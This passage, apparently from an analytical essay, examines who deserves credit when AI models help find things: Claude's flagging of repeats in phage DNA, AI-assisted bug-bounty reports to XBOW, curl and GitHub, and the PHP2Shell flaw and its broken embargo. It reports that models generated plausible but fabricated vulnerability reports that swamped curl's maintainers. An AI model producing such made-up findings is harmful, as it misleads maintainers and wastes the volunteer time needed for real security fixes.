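The logs are the best published evidence for Claude's role. Yoon and colleagues write that session transcripts show Claude recognising the repeats by examining the DNA. They also link this recognition to signals inside the model, Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. This suggests that Claude was responding to the sequence itself rather than reciting something from its training. The evidence is weaker on why Claude found the repeats worth pursuing, since training could have taught it that an array of repeats beside this sort of enzyme is interesting.

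Excerpts also can't show what the other agents did. There were 949 sessions, according to the technical report. An outsider who could read all of them could see whether other agents had passed over similar arrays, and why the agents preferred these 20 candidates to thousands of others.

People made the main choice of where to look. Yoon and colleagues chose reverse transcriptases as a test case, and they note that in bacteria these enzymes often work with a partner protein and with RNA encoded nearby, so anyone who looked beside the genes had some reason to expect to find one or the other. Biologists had also searched genomes for repeats before, and they first noticed CRISPR itself as an odd repeat. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin told CNN that such agents do "grunt work" very well if experts direct them, and pointed out that four of the report's six authors are senior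 molecular biologists.

The choice of enzyme family narrowed Claude's search without supplying the answer, like the security researcher's choice of library in the invented case. The choice people made after the search may matter more. Somebody presumably had to decide which of the 20 reports deserved laboratory work. If Claude had marked ART as the most promising, the reviewers added little by choosing it, but if Claude had written all 20 reports with equal enthusiasm, they made part of the discovery by picking it out.

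A rerun would be the most informative test, and it could take several forms:

- Anthropic could ask for anything odd in phage DNA, without naming an enzyme family, to measure how much that hint was worth.
- It could repeat the original search ten times. A result that appears every time is better evidence of ability than one that appears once.
- It could run a simple program that flags repeats near reverse transcriptases. If the program also found ART, the noticing was easy once someone had thought to look there.
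- It could ask the same model, with no database or internet access, what lies beside these enzymes in jumbo phages. A detailed answer would suggest that the model already knew.

The last of these bears most directly on Mestre's worry about training, although a model can fail to produce something it learned in training when asked. The technical report's abstract describes one survey and mentions no reruns. Outsiders can't easily do reruns now, because ART has been public since September and newer models may have been trained on text about it. Anthropic could still do them with the version of the model that did the search, if it kept the model from accessing anything published since.

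On the evidence so far, Claude probably noticed the repeats itself, though people had told it where to look. "Autonomous" describes the 21 hours reasonably well but the project as a whole poorly. In its own announcement, Anthropic describes its aim as having agents collaborate with humans "in every step of the process".

### Discoverer or instrument?

Even people who accept Anthropic's account of the search disagree about whether Claude discovered anything. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, which objects that AI companies insist their systems make discoveries themselves, rather than presenting them as tools for scientists, like microscopes or supercomputers. The article also cites a widely shared post, endorsed by the head of the drug company Eli Lilly, in which a biologist argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and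 repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does.

The history of CRISPR supports that argument. Japanese researchers reported the repeats in 1987, and about twenty years passed before anyone showed experimentally that they belong to an immune system. Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna won the 2020 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for turning the system into an editing tool. If ART followed the same course, Claude would have done the equivalent of the 1987 work.

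Biologists have also used AI in similar searches without calling it the discoverer. Feng Zhang's group at MIT found TIGR-Tas, another repeat-based system in phages, partly by using a language model trained on proteins. MIT's McGovern Institute credits the discovery to the researchers, who chose to start from the part of CRISPR's cutting enzyme that holds its guide RNA. Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food, AI-built ‘scientists’* describes a project in which AI agents planned much of the research. One of the scientists called the agents' plan "quite creative", but the article names Kyle Swanson, a doctoral student, as the study's leader.

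In February 2026, Anthropic's Jonah Cool described agents as taking over slow tasks so that humans could make the discoveries, according to Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026). But by September, Anthropic was using the headline "Claude discovers".

The best argument for calling Claude a discoverer comes from Yoon and colleagues. Ordinary genome-search software sorts results by features specified in advance, so it misses oddities that nobody thought to specify. Experts catch these by looking at the sequences themselves, and many important discoveries began that way, but no expert can look through billions of proteins. If the transcripts are accurate, Claude did what an expert does. Unlike a microscope, which leaves the biologist to notice what is strange, Claude noticed the repeats, checked whether the pattern was already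 known, and decided it was worth reporting. A doctoral student who did the same would expect credit for discovering the repeats.

Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN that an agent had taken a broad direction and used its own judgement about what mattered, which he regards as a real change. But he added that most of the work lies in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge.

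The microscope comparison seems wrong about the step in dispute, which is noticing the array. Zhang's language model is a better comparison for the sceptics, but it was a specialised component of a search that people designed, whereas Claude planned much of its own search. Critics have a stronger case when they say the find is small so far. The published evidence supports saying that Claude found an unusual array beside a known enzyme, but not that it discovered a new enzyme system, because nobody yet knows what the system does.

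Calling Claude a discoverer also doesn't make it accountable. Six people signed the technical report, and if the short RNAs turned out to be an artefact of the experiment, other biologists would write to them. Anthropic has in effect split the credit, naming Claude in the headline and its staff in the byline. The headline is also good advertising because Anthropic sells Claude, so readers have reason to want the full prompt and transcripts before accepting its wording.

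Most of the credit may still be available, because whoever works out what ART does will have a stronger claim than whoever first saw the repeats. Mestre's team has been studying these enzymes since 2022, and he says he has stopped using Claude.

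## Bug bounties when a model finds the flaw

A company that runs a bug bounty doesn't have to decide who discovered a flaw, because it pays for the report. If the report is valid, new and in scope, whoever sent it gets the money, whether a person or a model found the flaw. Biologists, by contrast, may argue for years over whether Claude discovered anything in those viruses.

A valid report describes a flaw that exists and matters for security. GitHub, where programmers store and share code, wants a working demonstration of what an attacker could achieve, and treats a report as incomplete if it only argues that something "could lead to" harm. A report is in scope if it concerns a product and a kind of flaw that the owner has offered to pay for. It is new if nobody, including the owner, already knows about the flaw. An older version of Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* applied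 the newness condition to fuzzing, in which a program feeds software malformed input until something breaks. Google did not object to automation, but it was very unlikely to pay for a flaw found this way if the flaw was less than seven days old, because its own fuzzers had often found it too.

Companies that pay for bug reports also may not know what part the recipient played in the discovery. *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*, by the security company Sophos, describes a $20,000 reward to a pseudonymous researcher who did not want credit. Sophos later found that attackers had been exploiting the flaw before the report arrived. The researcher claimed to be in Japan but was using a device in China, where Sophos believes the attackers were based. Sophos does not have enough evidence to connect the researcher to the attackers, but it may have paid someone who had already profited from the flaw.

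### XBOW's leaderboard position and its Chrome reward

HackerOne runs bounty programmes for many companies and ranks bug reporters by reputation. HackerOne co-founder Prins writes in *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity* that the company had begun admitting AI "hackbots" under special rules. On 24 June 2025 the security company XBOW announced that its autonomous tester had reached the top of the US leaderboard. The tester had reported 285 vulnerabilities, according to NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*.

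XBOW used validators rather than a language model to decide which of its findings were real. Validators are ordinary programs that test a claimed flaw and give the same answer every time. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a New York University professor who works at XBOW, said he hoped he had given his audience "lots of good reasons not to trust language models" on that point. This resembles the use of Lean in mathematics, where a model can make many mistakes as long as a separate program catches them.

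The leaderboard listed XBOW, so the company got the reputation, and presumably the bounties too. Individual researchers were now competing with a firm that could run its system around the clock. Prins wrote that HackerOne was working on separate rankings for individuals and companies.

In 2026 XBOW won a much larger reward. Its researchers used agents running OpenAI's public model GPT-5.6 Sol to combine three previously unknown flaws in Google's Chrome browser into a complete attack. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) reports that Google confirmed and fixed all three flaws and paid XBOW its top bounty of $250,000. A human researcher known as Micky had earned the same amount in 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Chrome Sandbox Escape Earns Researcher $250,000*, so Google's top reward was the same with or without agents.

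XBOW built the winning attack between 2 and 7 August and spent about $40,000 on AI charges. Dolan-Gavitt estimated that a team of four would once have needed six to nine months. But the six days followed months of preparation, including an earlier attack that took two months. XBOW nearly lost the reward because the flaws had to be new, and Google already knew about one of those used in a version of the attack. XBOW replaced it with one of the spares it had prepared.

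The agents searched the code, tested ideas and wrote first drafts of the attack. People chose what to attack, provided background information, questioned the agents' findings and selected the parts to combine. Google's release notes credit Dolan-Gavitt, of XBOW, with two of the flaws. XBOW received the bounty money and plans to spend it on securing non-governmental organisations, according to 中央社's *XBOW因發現影響十億使用者的漏洞而獲獎* (2026), a Chinese translation of the company's press release. In the same press release, OpenAI's Clint Gibler credits an XBOW researcher who used OpenAI's models. OpenAI therefore earned a usage fee as a supplier and did not claim the discovery.

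### A reporter with two free models

*I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how Greg Otto, a reporter at the news site CyberScoop who had no coding experience, found a flaw in six hours with two free models. The flaw was in WPIDE, an add-on for the website software WordPress with more than 40,000 active installations. A third party validated his report 24 hours after he sent it, and the flaw received a CVE identifier.

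In his article, Otto presents himself as the person who found and reported the flaw with help from AI, though at one point he writes "I (We?)". He was clearly the reporter in the CVE Program's sense. It is harder to decide whether he was also the finder. Google's model Gemini suggested looking at WordPress add-ons, particularly those that handle files. Otto picked WPIDE himself, but then did "exactly what the AI told me", following terms he did not understand "like directions on a map".

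He deserves credit for deciding to look, for avoiding software where a mistake could do real damage, and for testing the flaw and reporting it privately. Those decisions were about conduct more than code. Dolan-Gavitt made technical judgements that his agents could not yet make reliably, which would give him a better claim to be called a finder even if nobody had paid him. A bounty programme can reflect this difference only indirectly, by paying much more for flaws that still take skill to find.

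### The end of curl's bounty

Someone has to check every report, including the false ones. curl, a free program and library for transferring data, has perhaps thirty billion installations and a small team of maintainers. By mid-2026, its founder, Daniel Stenberg, was spending almost all his working days on security reports. In his blog post *The pressure*, he lists the work: verifying the claim, judging its importance, writing a patch, working out when the mistake entered the code, writing a public advisory, and corresponding with the reporter.

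curl had offered a bounty since April 2019. It led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and cost a little over $100,000, which an outside fund called the Internet Bug Bounty paid. For years more than 15% of reports were real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share dropped below 5%, as people sent in plausible reports that a model had made up. curl stopped paying at the end of January 2026. Its notice, which TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes, blamed the bounty for giving people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

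The made-up reports soon disappeared. By April the confirmed share was back to about 15% or 16%, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026). The evidence is mixed on whether the bounty money had been the problem. The programming projects Ruby, Node and Rails paid bounties in 2025 without a comparable surge. Models also improved in early 2026, and people working on Firefox, git, the Linux kernel and many other projects told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend. Better models may explain most of the recovery in quality.

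Ending the bounty reduced the number of reports only briefly. They soon arrived at twice the 2025 rate, and at about ten a day during one stretch of October, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. Some of the people sending them wanted credit more than money. In June the security company AISLE (2026) advertised that its analyser had found six curl vulnerabilities, more than twice as many as "the nearest AI security platform". For a company that sells such a tool, a published list of CVEs in famous software is worth more than a small bounty.

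Since 26 October, curl has handled minor and moderate flaws in public and kept only serious ones private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, explains that the maintainers were overloaded and that outsiders can now help assess reports and write advisories. Attackers can read the reports too, but curl no longer had enough people to manage an embargo on lesser flaws.

### What cheap discovery does to prices

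When a model lowers the cost of finding possible flaws, false reports multiply, and accurate ones can also overwhelm a programme. Suppose a company pays $1,000 for each valid flaw. Finding a possible flaw and writing it up used to take $200 worth of a researcher's time, so a report was worth sending only if it had at least a one-in-five chance of being valid. With a model, the cost falls to $5, and a one-in-two-hundred chance is enough. An engineer still needs three hours, at $100 an hour, to check each report.

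| In one month | Before AI | Cheap, careless reports | Cheap, accurate reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Valid flaws | 3 | 5 | 80 |
| Hours of checking | 30 | 300 | 300 |
| Cost of checking | $3,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Bounties paid | $3,000 | $5,000 | $80,000 |
| Total cost per valid flaw | $2,000 | $7,000 | $1,375 |

The careless reporters spend $500 in total and collect $5,000, while the company spends $30,000 on checking reports to find five flaws. The company could make reporters as selective as before by cutting the bounty to $25, but then nobody would work on a difficult flaw. A $195 fee for each submission would make them equally selective without reducing the reward. The curl project rejected a fee because international payments and refunds would create more work and the fee would keep out some people with genuine findings.

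Accurate reports lower the cost per flaw, but the monthly bill rises from $6,000 to $110,000, and checking the reports takes nearly two full-time engineers before any repairs begin. Cutting the bounty to $100 would save $72,000 but wouldn't reduce the engineers' hours.

Sophos' own figures suggest that checking was a large expense even before the recent surge. Since December 2017 it has received 7,091 submissions and paid $599,695 for 1,343 of them, or about $85 per submission received. At the example's rate of $300 a report, checking would have cost more than three times as much as the rewards. That estimate is probably too high, since an engineer can reject some reports in minutes, but others take much longer. Sophos engineers spent part of a weekend trying to reproduce one vivid report before discovering that it was entirely fabricated.

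Several programmes have cut what they pay for lesser flaws. If a report leads to a fix but doesn't show a significant security risk, GitHub now sends the reporter branded merchandise instead of money. These cuts make sense if models find such flaws most easily, and Prins had already advised companies to review their rewards for this reason.

In July 2026 GitHub split its programme in two. Anyone can use the public one, but researchers who have proved themselves earn three to four times as much in a private one:

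| Severity | Public programme | Private programme |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

A newcomer qualifies for the private programme with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low ones. GitHub also limits newcomers to four submissions until they have a record of good reports. This limit works like the fee in the example, because a careless report uses up one of the four chances, but the limit costs an honest newcomer nothing. The difference in pay is harder on newcomers. Somebody like Otto, who finds one moderate flaw and goes back to his job, would get $2,000 for a report that earns a regular $7,500.

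In the spring, Google cut Chrome's base reward for memory-safety flaws to $500 and dropped some bonuses because of a flood of AI-generated reports, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. It kept the $250,000 top reward, and SecurityWeek noted that it still expected to pay out more in 2026 than its record $17.1 million in 2025. On 13 October, Google raised the base reward to $2,000 and offered up to $20,000 for high-impact flaws, according to *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs* (Gangwar, 2026). *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts* (Kovacs, 2026) describes the new rewards as focused on complex flaws. Google may have found that $500 was too little for work that models do not yet make easy.

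An owner also has reason to pay less for an easy find if several people with similar models will probably report the same flaw within a week. The first report then gives the owner little more than a week's head start. That week can matter a great deal if attackers have the same models, so the report may still be urgent, but its value no longer depends on the sender's rare skill.

### Who has to check a report

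Prins advised companies to drop blanket bans on automated testing and judge the quality of the findings. He also told them to "treat AIs like humans" and hold the AIs accountable for useful reports. A programme can hold an account's owner accountable by lowering the account's reputation or banning it, but these penalties don't affect how well the model works for other customers.

GitHub welcomes AI tools, but researchers must validate a tool's output before submitting it, and "the human researcher is accountable for the accuracy of the submission." Chromium's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ* asks for numbered steps and an attached file that reproduces the problem, on the engineer's own machine where possible. Bugcrowd, another bounty platform, has permanently banned accounts for mass-producing submissions, according to Sophos.

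These rules are weaker than STOC's requirement that an author explain the work on video. A reporter who runs a reliable test can satisfy GitHub without understanding why the flaw exists, and so could XBOW's validators. curl comes closer to STOC by telling reporters to explain issues briefly "in your own human voice" and not to paste in long AI-generated explanations. Stenberg suspects that some people paste such text with proposed code changes because they don't understand the changes. A model can also imitate a brief human voice, so the rule depends on reporters' honesty, but a maintainer who asks a follow-up question will often find out if someone has broken it.

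Demanding stronger proof increases the risk that researchers will disturb real systems or see customers' data, which is why programmes have traditionally told them to stop at the first sign of a flaw. Sophos thinks programmes may now have to let trusted researchers go further, under controlled conditions, because a demonstrated attack is much harder to fabricate than a description of one. It also suggests planting fake flaws that no careful researcher would report, to identify people who submit a model's output without checking it.

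### Paying for results or for checking and repair

Paying by result has advantages. The owner does not need to know how much the model did, which avoids disputes like those that followed the Navier–Stokes and ART announcements. People without degrees or contacts can compete. The finder bears the risk of failure, as XBOW did in the months before August, when Google owed it nothing for failed attempts. Paying by result is probably still the best arrangement for difficult flaws in a rich company's product.

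Bug bounties work badly for easy flaws in software that volunteers maintain, because the finder can collect the bounty while the maintainers do the harder work unpaid. The maintainers can't simply refuse that work. Stenberg (2026) argues in *ignore the slop* that ignoring a real vulnerability because AI found it would betray curl's users. He adds that the law doesn't force an open-source project to fix flaws, though some curl developers have contracts that require them to supply secure releases.

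Rewarding fixes would help less than it might seem. Stenberg's *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), a set of slides from October, describes reports as easy to generate, hard to process, and rarely accompanied by fixes. But it identifies the main burden as assessment, which takes hours to days for each issue. Once the team has confirmed a flaw, the fix is usually quick. A bounty for patches would therefore pay for the quicker part of the maintainers' work and attract AI-written patches that somebody also has to review.

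Paying people by the hour to check reports gives them no reason to hurry, and paying them for each confirmed flaw gives them a reason to confirm doubtful ones. Steady salaries avoid both problems. Stenberg wants more of the companies that depend on curl to buy support contracts, which would pay for additional developers. But every company gets the improved software whether or not it contributes, so each has a reason to let the others pay.

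Defenders of bounties can object that a finder who gets nothing from the owner may sell the flaw to criminals. People kept reporting flaws to curl without a reward, but this is only partly reassuring. By mid-2026 curl had not had a high-severity vulnerability since October 2023, so criminals may have had little to buy. The danger is greater with flaws like those in XBOW's Chrome attack. It therefore seems right to keep large rewards for severe and difficult flaws, and to move money from the easy ones to the people who assess reports. Reporters of easy flaws would still be named in the advisory, which many of them seem to want.

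### Should a developer collect the bounty?

XBOW bought access to its model from OpenAI. A developer that searches for flaws with its own model has a weaker claim to the reward, even though its report may be just as useful.

The case for paying the model's developer is that a flaw is equally dangerous whoever reports it, and a developer that can recover its computing costs will look harder. It would be odd for Google to pay an outsider for a flaw that an OpenAI model found but refuse OpenAI the same sum for the same report. OpenAI could also get around a ban on paying developers by letting a partner submit the findings.

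But a developer can search at a scale no outsider can match, possibly with unreleased models, and could use up a budget that the owner set aside to attract independent researchers. It would also profit from a problem it helped to create, since its models make it easier for attackers to find flaws and for strangers to send bad reports. If its model had written the faulty code, the developer would receive a reward for finding its own model's mistake. An AI company in the CVE Program's pilot may also issue the identifier that certifies its own finding, which it should not do when it stands to earn money from the flaw.

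Anthropic's work with curl shows what a developer can do without a bounty. curl enrolled in OSS-Scanner, a service through which Anthropic searches open-source projects for vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, recounts that the first email, on 5 November, contained 45 claimed vulnerabilities, each with a way to reproduce it and many with a suggested patch. According to the maintainers' assessment on daniel.haxx.se, five of the 45 (11%) were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. The remaining report was backwards, since its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

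curl had asked for the scan, and 36 ordinary bugs are useful to know about. Stenberg considers the reports high in quality but far too eager to call bugs vulnerabilities. Even so, the maintainers had to do the sorting. At the worked example's rate, checking all 45 would have cost $13,500, or $2,700 for each real vulnerability. A bounty for the five would have gone to Anthropic and covered none of that.

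A sensible rule would let a developer collect bounties from a large company that has explicitly invited it to, if the developer discloses its role and has people verify each finding first. The developer should not take money from funds meant for open-source software. When it sends volunteers a large batch of reports, it should pay them for the time they spend reviewing, including time spent on reports that turn out to be wrong. Paying them would also give the developer a reason to check its model's findings more carefully before sending them.

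## PHP2Shell: a flaw found with AI, shared credit and a broken embargo

An AI company can also pay other people to use its models to look for flaws. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI funded an audit of PHP, the programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. Within days the security firm Calif found a way for an outsider to run code on web servers without logging in. On 21 October PHP's developers released fixes for two related flaws, together called PHP2Shell. Three organisations had reported the problem by then, and PHP's own developers had noticed signs of it two years earlier. Nearly a hundred companies were supposed to keep the flaws secret until the fixes were ready, but the news leaked two days before the planned release.

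### Warnings since 2004

Calif's *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities* begins in 2004, when Stefan Esser, who now works at Calif, found that attackers could exploit how PHP behaved when it reached its memory limit. He kept his attack private because he thought the flaw was so dangerous. In 2020 someone told the PHP project that PHP did not always clean up after running out of memory, but the problem looked harmless and little came of the report.

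In 2024 the security company Quarkslab spent two months on PHP's first outside audit in years. The Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public funder, commissioned the audit, and a limited budget narrowed its scope, according to the PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025). Calif writes that the auditors rediscovered the memory problem. But the foundation, a non-profit that pays several PHP developers, is better placed to know, and it says in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) that one of its contract developers found the first signs while fixing something else Quarkslab had reported.

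The developers suspected that an attacker could exploit the problem but found no way to do it. They drafted several fixes, but each had a serious drawback. One would have broken existing software, another could have given attackers a new way to knock sites offline, and a third required changes to many add-ons that other people maintain. The security team made decisions by consensus but could not agree, and it stopped and restarted the work over many months. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure".

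Calif began its audit on 30 July 2026 as part of Patch the Planet, a programme that OpenAI describes as pairing AI-assisted research with expert human review (*Patch the Planet*, 2026). Calif did not expect to find anything critical, because others had already used AI to check PHP. But on 1 August, after asking questions that built on Esser's old findings, its researchers found the first part of what became a working attack. Calif reported the flaw on 11 August, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. On 24 August, Wiz, a Google-owned security company, reported further ways to exploit it.

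Calif had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), Wiz used the same model along with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and a tool of its own. From 11 August, the fix was the top priority for everyone working on security at the foundation.

### Who gets the credit

PHP's official advisory credits researchers from Calif, Wiz and OpenAI together. The companies tell the story differently when they speak for themselves.

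The title of OpenAI's October announcement, *Patch the Planet*, includes the words "agents uncover critical vulnerabilities", but the text assigns credit more carefully. It says that Calif identified a critical flaw using GPT-5.6 Sol, that Wiz found both flaws independently, and that PHP's maintainers led the repairs. Some press headlines also credited AI, including *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026). Calif says that it used only generally available models and that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model. The PHP Foundation says that its own developer had seen the problem in 2024.

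All three have something to gain from their versions. OpenAI sells models, and Calif sells expertise. The foundation was asking companies for money, so it had reason to present its developers as capable but overstretched. The foundation and Calif even disagree about how PHP came to be audited. The foundation says it got PHP into OpenAI's programme, while Calif says it picked PHP as a target and then invited the foundation to take part.

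Still, nobody fought over priority as Buckmaster and OpenAI did over Navier–Stokes. One reason is that all the finders reported privately to the PHP security team, which could record the dates and had no stake in which company came first. Mathematicians have no equivalent team to hold unpublished proofs. An advisory can also name several finders without making them share a prize.

The advisory's list leaves out some people with a fair claim to credit. The developer who saw the first signs in 2024 didn't work for any of the three companies, and as far as anyone has said, the person who reported the clean-up problem in 2020 didn't either. The credit within Calif also needs dividing. The foundation names Ryan A as the researcher who reported the flaw, but Greig (2026) notes in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that Calif credited another researcher with discovering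 it and developing the attack.

The optional roles in a CVE record could cover most of this, and they include one for whoever writes the fix. Applied to PHP2Shell, they might look like this:

| Contribution | Who made it | Suitable role |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the first signs in 2024 | A developer under contract to the PHP Foundation | Finder, arguably |
| Showed that attackers could exploit the problem, and reported it | Calif | Finder and reporter |
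| Found the problem independently | OpenAI and Wiz | Finder and reporter |
| Helped to search the code | GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon | Tool |
| Paid for Calif's audit | OpenAI | Sponsor |
| Wrote the fixes | PHP developers Ilija, Arnaud and Jakub | Remediation developer |

The 2024 developer is only arguably the "finder", because a flaw counts as a vulnerability only if someone can exploit it, and in 2024 nobody had shown that anyone could exploit this one.

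In practice, people fill in credits much less carefully. Searching for "OpenAI" in CIRCL's *Vulnerability Credits*, a list from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, returns 27 different entries. The most common, on 26 advisories, thanks Paul Bottinelli of the security firm Trail of Bits "in collaboration with OpenAI". Others name a person and an employer, or only a team. "OpenAI Security Research" is listed twice, once for 18 advisories and once for 7 more, because one entry begins with a stray comma. Counting contributions from these records would give the wrong totals.

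Four advisories credit a model by name, "openai/gpt-5.5-cyber-preview (reasoning level: high)". This is more informative than "found with AI", because another researcher could try the same model at the same setting. But a maintainer with a question about the flaw needs a person to contact, so a record that names a model as the tool should also name the person who ran it.

### What the models added

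According to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*, researchers using AI turned a bug that had "stumped human developers" into working attacks in two weeks. The headline is roughly right about the speed but unfair to the developers. In 2024 they had more pressing problems with clear consequences, and the few people who knew that part of PHP well had many other duties. They might have found the attack too if someone had paid them to work on nothing else for two weeks.

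The models helped to produce a working attack, which mattered because in 2024 PHP's developers had little more than the kind of "could lead to" argument that GitHub's bounty programme rejects as incomplete. They were weighing a theoretical danger against the certain damage that each fix would do. Once Calif showed them the attack, they could no longer put off the decision.

How much the model contributed depends on how much direction it needed. Earlier in 2026, the PHP project had its code scanned with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and the result gives some support to Calif's account. The foundation says the full danger became clear only with the August reports, so a strong model had apparently scanned the code without revealing how serious the problem was. Calif's researchers knew from Esser's work where PHP had been weak before.

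The best evidence on the other side comes from Chainguard, a company that distributes secured versions of open-source software. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, says that on 16 October one of the original researchers mentioned that something was coming in PHP. He says Chainguard found the same problem that night with its own tools and a leading AI model, using only a basic prompt to look for bad vulnerabilities. If he is right, finding the flaw did not require knowing about 2004. But Chainguard knew there was something serious to find, which would have been a good reason to keep searching if its first attempts failed.

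So Calif deserves most of the credit for the discovery, and the model should be credited as more than a convenience. Calif knew where to look from Esser's old work, but that had been public for 22 years, and the 2020 report for six. The 2024 suspicion was probably harder for outsiders to learn about. Quarkslab's *PHP-SRC audit* (Loayza Meneses, Bossuat and colleagues, February 2025) withheld the details of security problems until PHP had fixed them.

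### How the secret got out

PHP's developers can't send a fix straight to most users, as a browser maker can. They publish source code, and most people get PHP from someone else, such as Debian, Red Hat or a hosting company, each of which had to prepare its own fixed version. *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026), an interview with the engineer who handled communication for the security team, explains that the team also helped prepare fixes for versions it no longer supports. It worked with firewall companies such as Cloudflare so that they could block attacks on sites that were slow to update. OpenAI and Wiz contacted large cloud companies that the team did not know how to reach. All of these organisations had to know about the flaws before the public did.

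| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 October | Chainguard hears that something is coming in PHP and finds the flaw, by Lorenc's account |
| 17 October | Someone tries the attack on one of Amazon's decoy servers |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The two CVE numbers begin to circulate online |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its attack by mistake |
| 21 October, from about 02:00 | Amazon sees more attempts, apparently from several attackers |
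| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes versions of PHP containing the fix |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the fixes, a day earlier than planned |

People posted the CVE numbers with a wrong release time and an exaggerated severity score, but no technical details, according to Constantin's *A structural failure* (2026). One of them, petecooper, a user of the forum Hacker News, later apologised. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that petecooper had wanted to alert people who update PHP on a regular schedule, and had not known about any embargo. Other users were leaking the news too.

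PHP's developers responded by announcing the release and moving it from 22 to 21 October. They could not publish immediately because distributors were still packaging the fix. *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* (Redmond, 2026) quotes their announcement, which left out what the flaws were and which versions they affected. The developers reserved the right to release earlier if details became public or evidence of active exploitation appeared. The EU's and Britain's cybersecurity agencies advised organisations to take systems offline, and hundreds of websites went offline.

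Calif's video did more damage than the CVE numbers. It showed the attack working and revealed further details, and copies kept circulating after Calif deleted it. The foundation says this sped up others' efforts to build their own attacks.

Chainguard, like other distributors, had received the fix in advance. It published the fix more than six hours early, which the foundation says let attackers study it "while every other PHP user was still waiting for the release". Chainguard did not answer Greig's questions at the time, but Lorenc gave his side in a LinkedIn post, which Barnes (2026) summarises in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*. Lorenc apologised to the maintainers for the extra stress. He said that several security companies in the group had confirmed seeing exploits in the wild by Tuesday night, that disclosure guidelines allow early release in that case, and that he told the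 group at once. He added that the flaw had been easy to find, that much was already public, and that anyone, not just customers, could download Chainguard's versions.

Nils Adermann, who sits on the foundation's board and wrote its statement, replied that the companies had reported only probing and attempts to exploit the flaw. He said Chainguard had acted without communicating with the PHP team. Both this and Lorenc's claim to have told the group may be true, since neither says exactly who was told what, or when.

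### Did the attacks succeed?

Later reports suggest Lorenc was more justified about the danger than Adermann allowed. Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, quotes Amazon's finding that someone using an anonymising network had tried the attack four days before disclosure. Amazon doesn't know how that person learned of the flaw, or whether any of the early attempts would have worked on a real system. The PHP security team had found no working attack by the time the fix came out.

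Within days, on 24 October, decoy servers belonging to Adel Karimi, who leads detection and response at the AI company Perplexity, recorded attackers running commands on them. Two days later CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added both flaws to its list of flaws that attackers have exploited. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell flaws exploited*, notes that CISA named no victims and did not describe its evidence, and that Karimi's evidence concerns only one of the flaws. Karimi also warned that his decoys were configured in a way that favours the attack. The Israeli security company Dream says that attackers combined PHP2Shell with another flaw to take full control of 25 servers, some of them linked to the US government, which would mean that the victims included real organisations.

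But by late October, when SC Media UK published *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, attacks had not reached the scale that people feared. There had been many attempts, and *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports mass activity soon after the release. Wiz knew of private attacks that worked against a variety of targets, but of no public attack that would work against whatever server an attacker chose. Busy servers are much harder to exploit than a quiet machine set up for a demonstration.

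### Who could have prevented what

The PHP security team could have prevented the two-year delay. It lacked money and people, and the companies that make their living from PHP but contribute nothing share the blame for that. But the requirement for consensus was the team's own. Without more money or people, it could have decided by majority vote or required someone senior to settle stalled security fixes, and it has since moved towards majority decisions. However, the team was choosing between certain damage and a risk that nobody had demonstrated.

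Whoever gave petecooper the CVE numbers could have prevented that leak. According to petecooper, this contact said there was no embargo. People can't be expected to keep an embargo they don't know about, but petecooper had unpublished details of a critical flaw and could have checked with the PHP team first.

The video was Calif's mistake alone. Calif had no technical need to have one ready to publish before the fix was out. A video of an attack is useful publicity and in effect a claim to credit, so Calif's wish to be recognised as the finder helped put PHP's users at risk.

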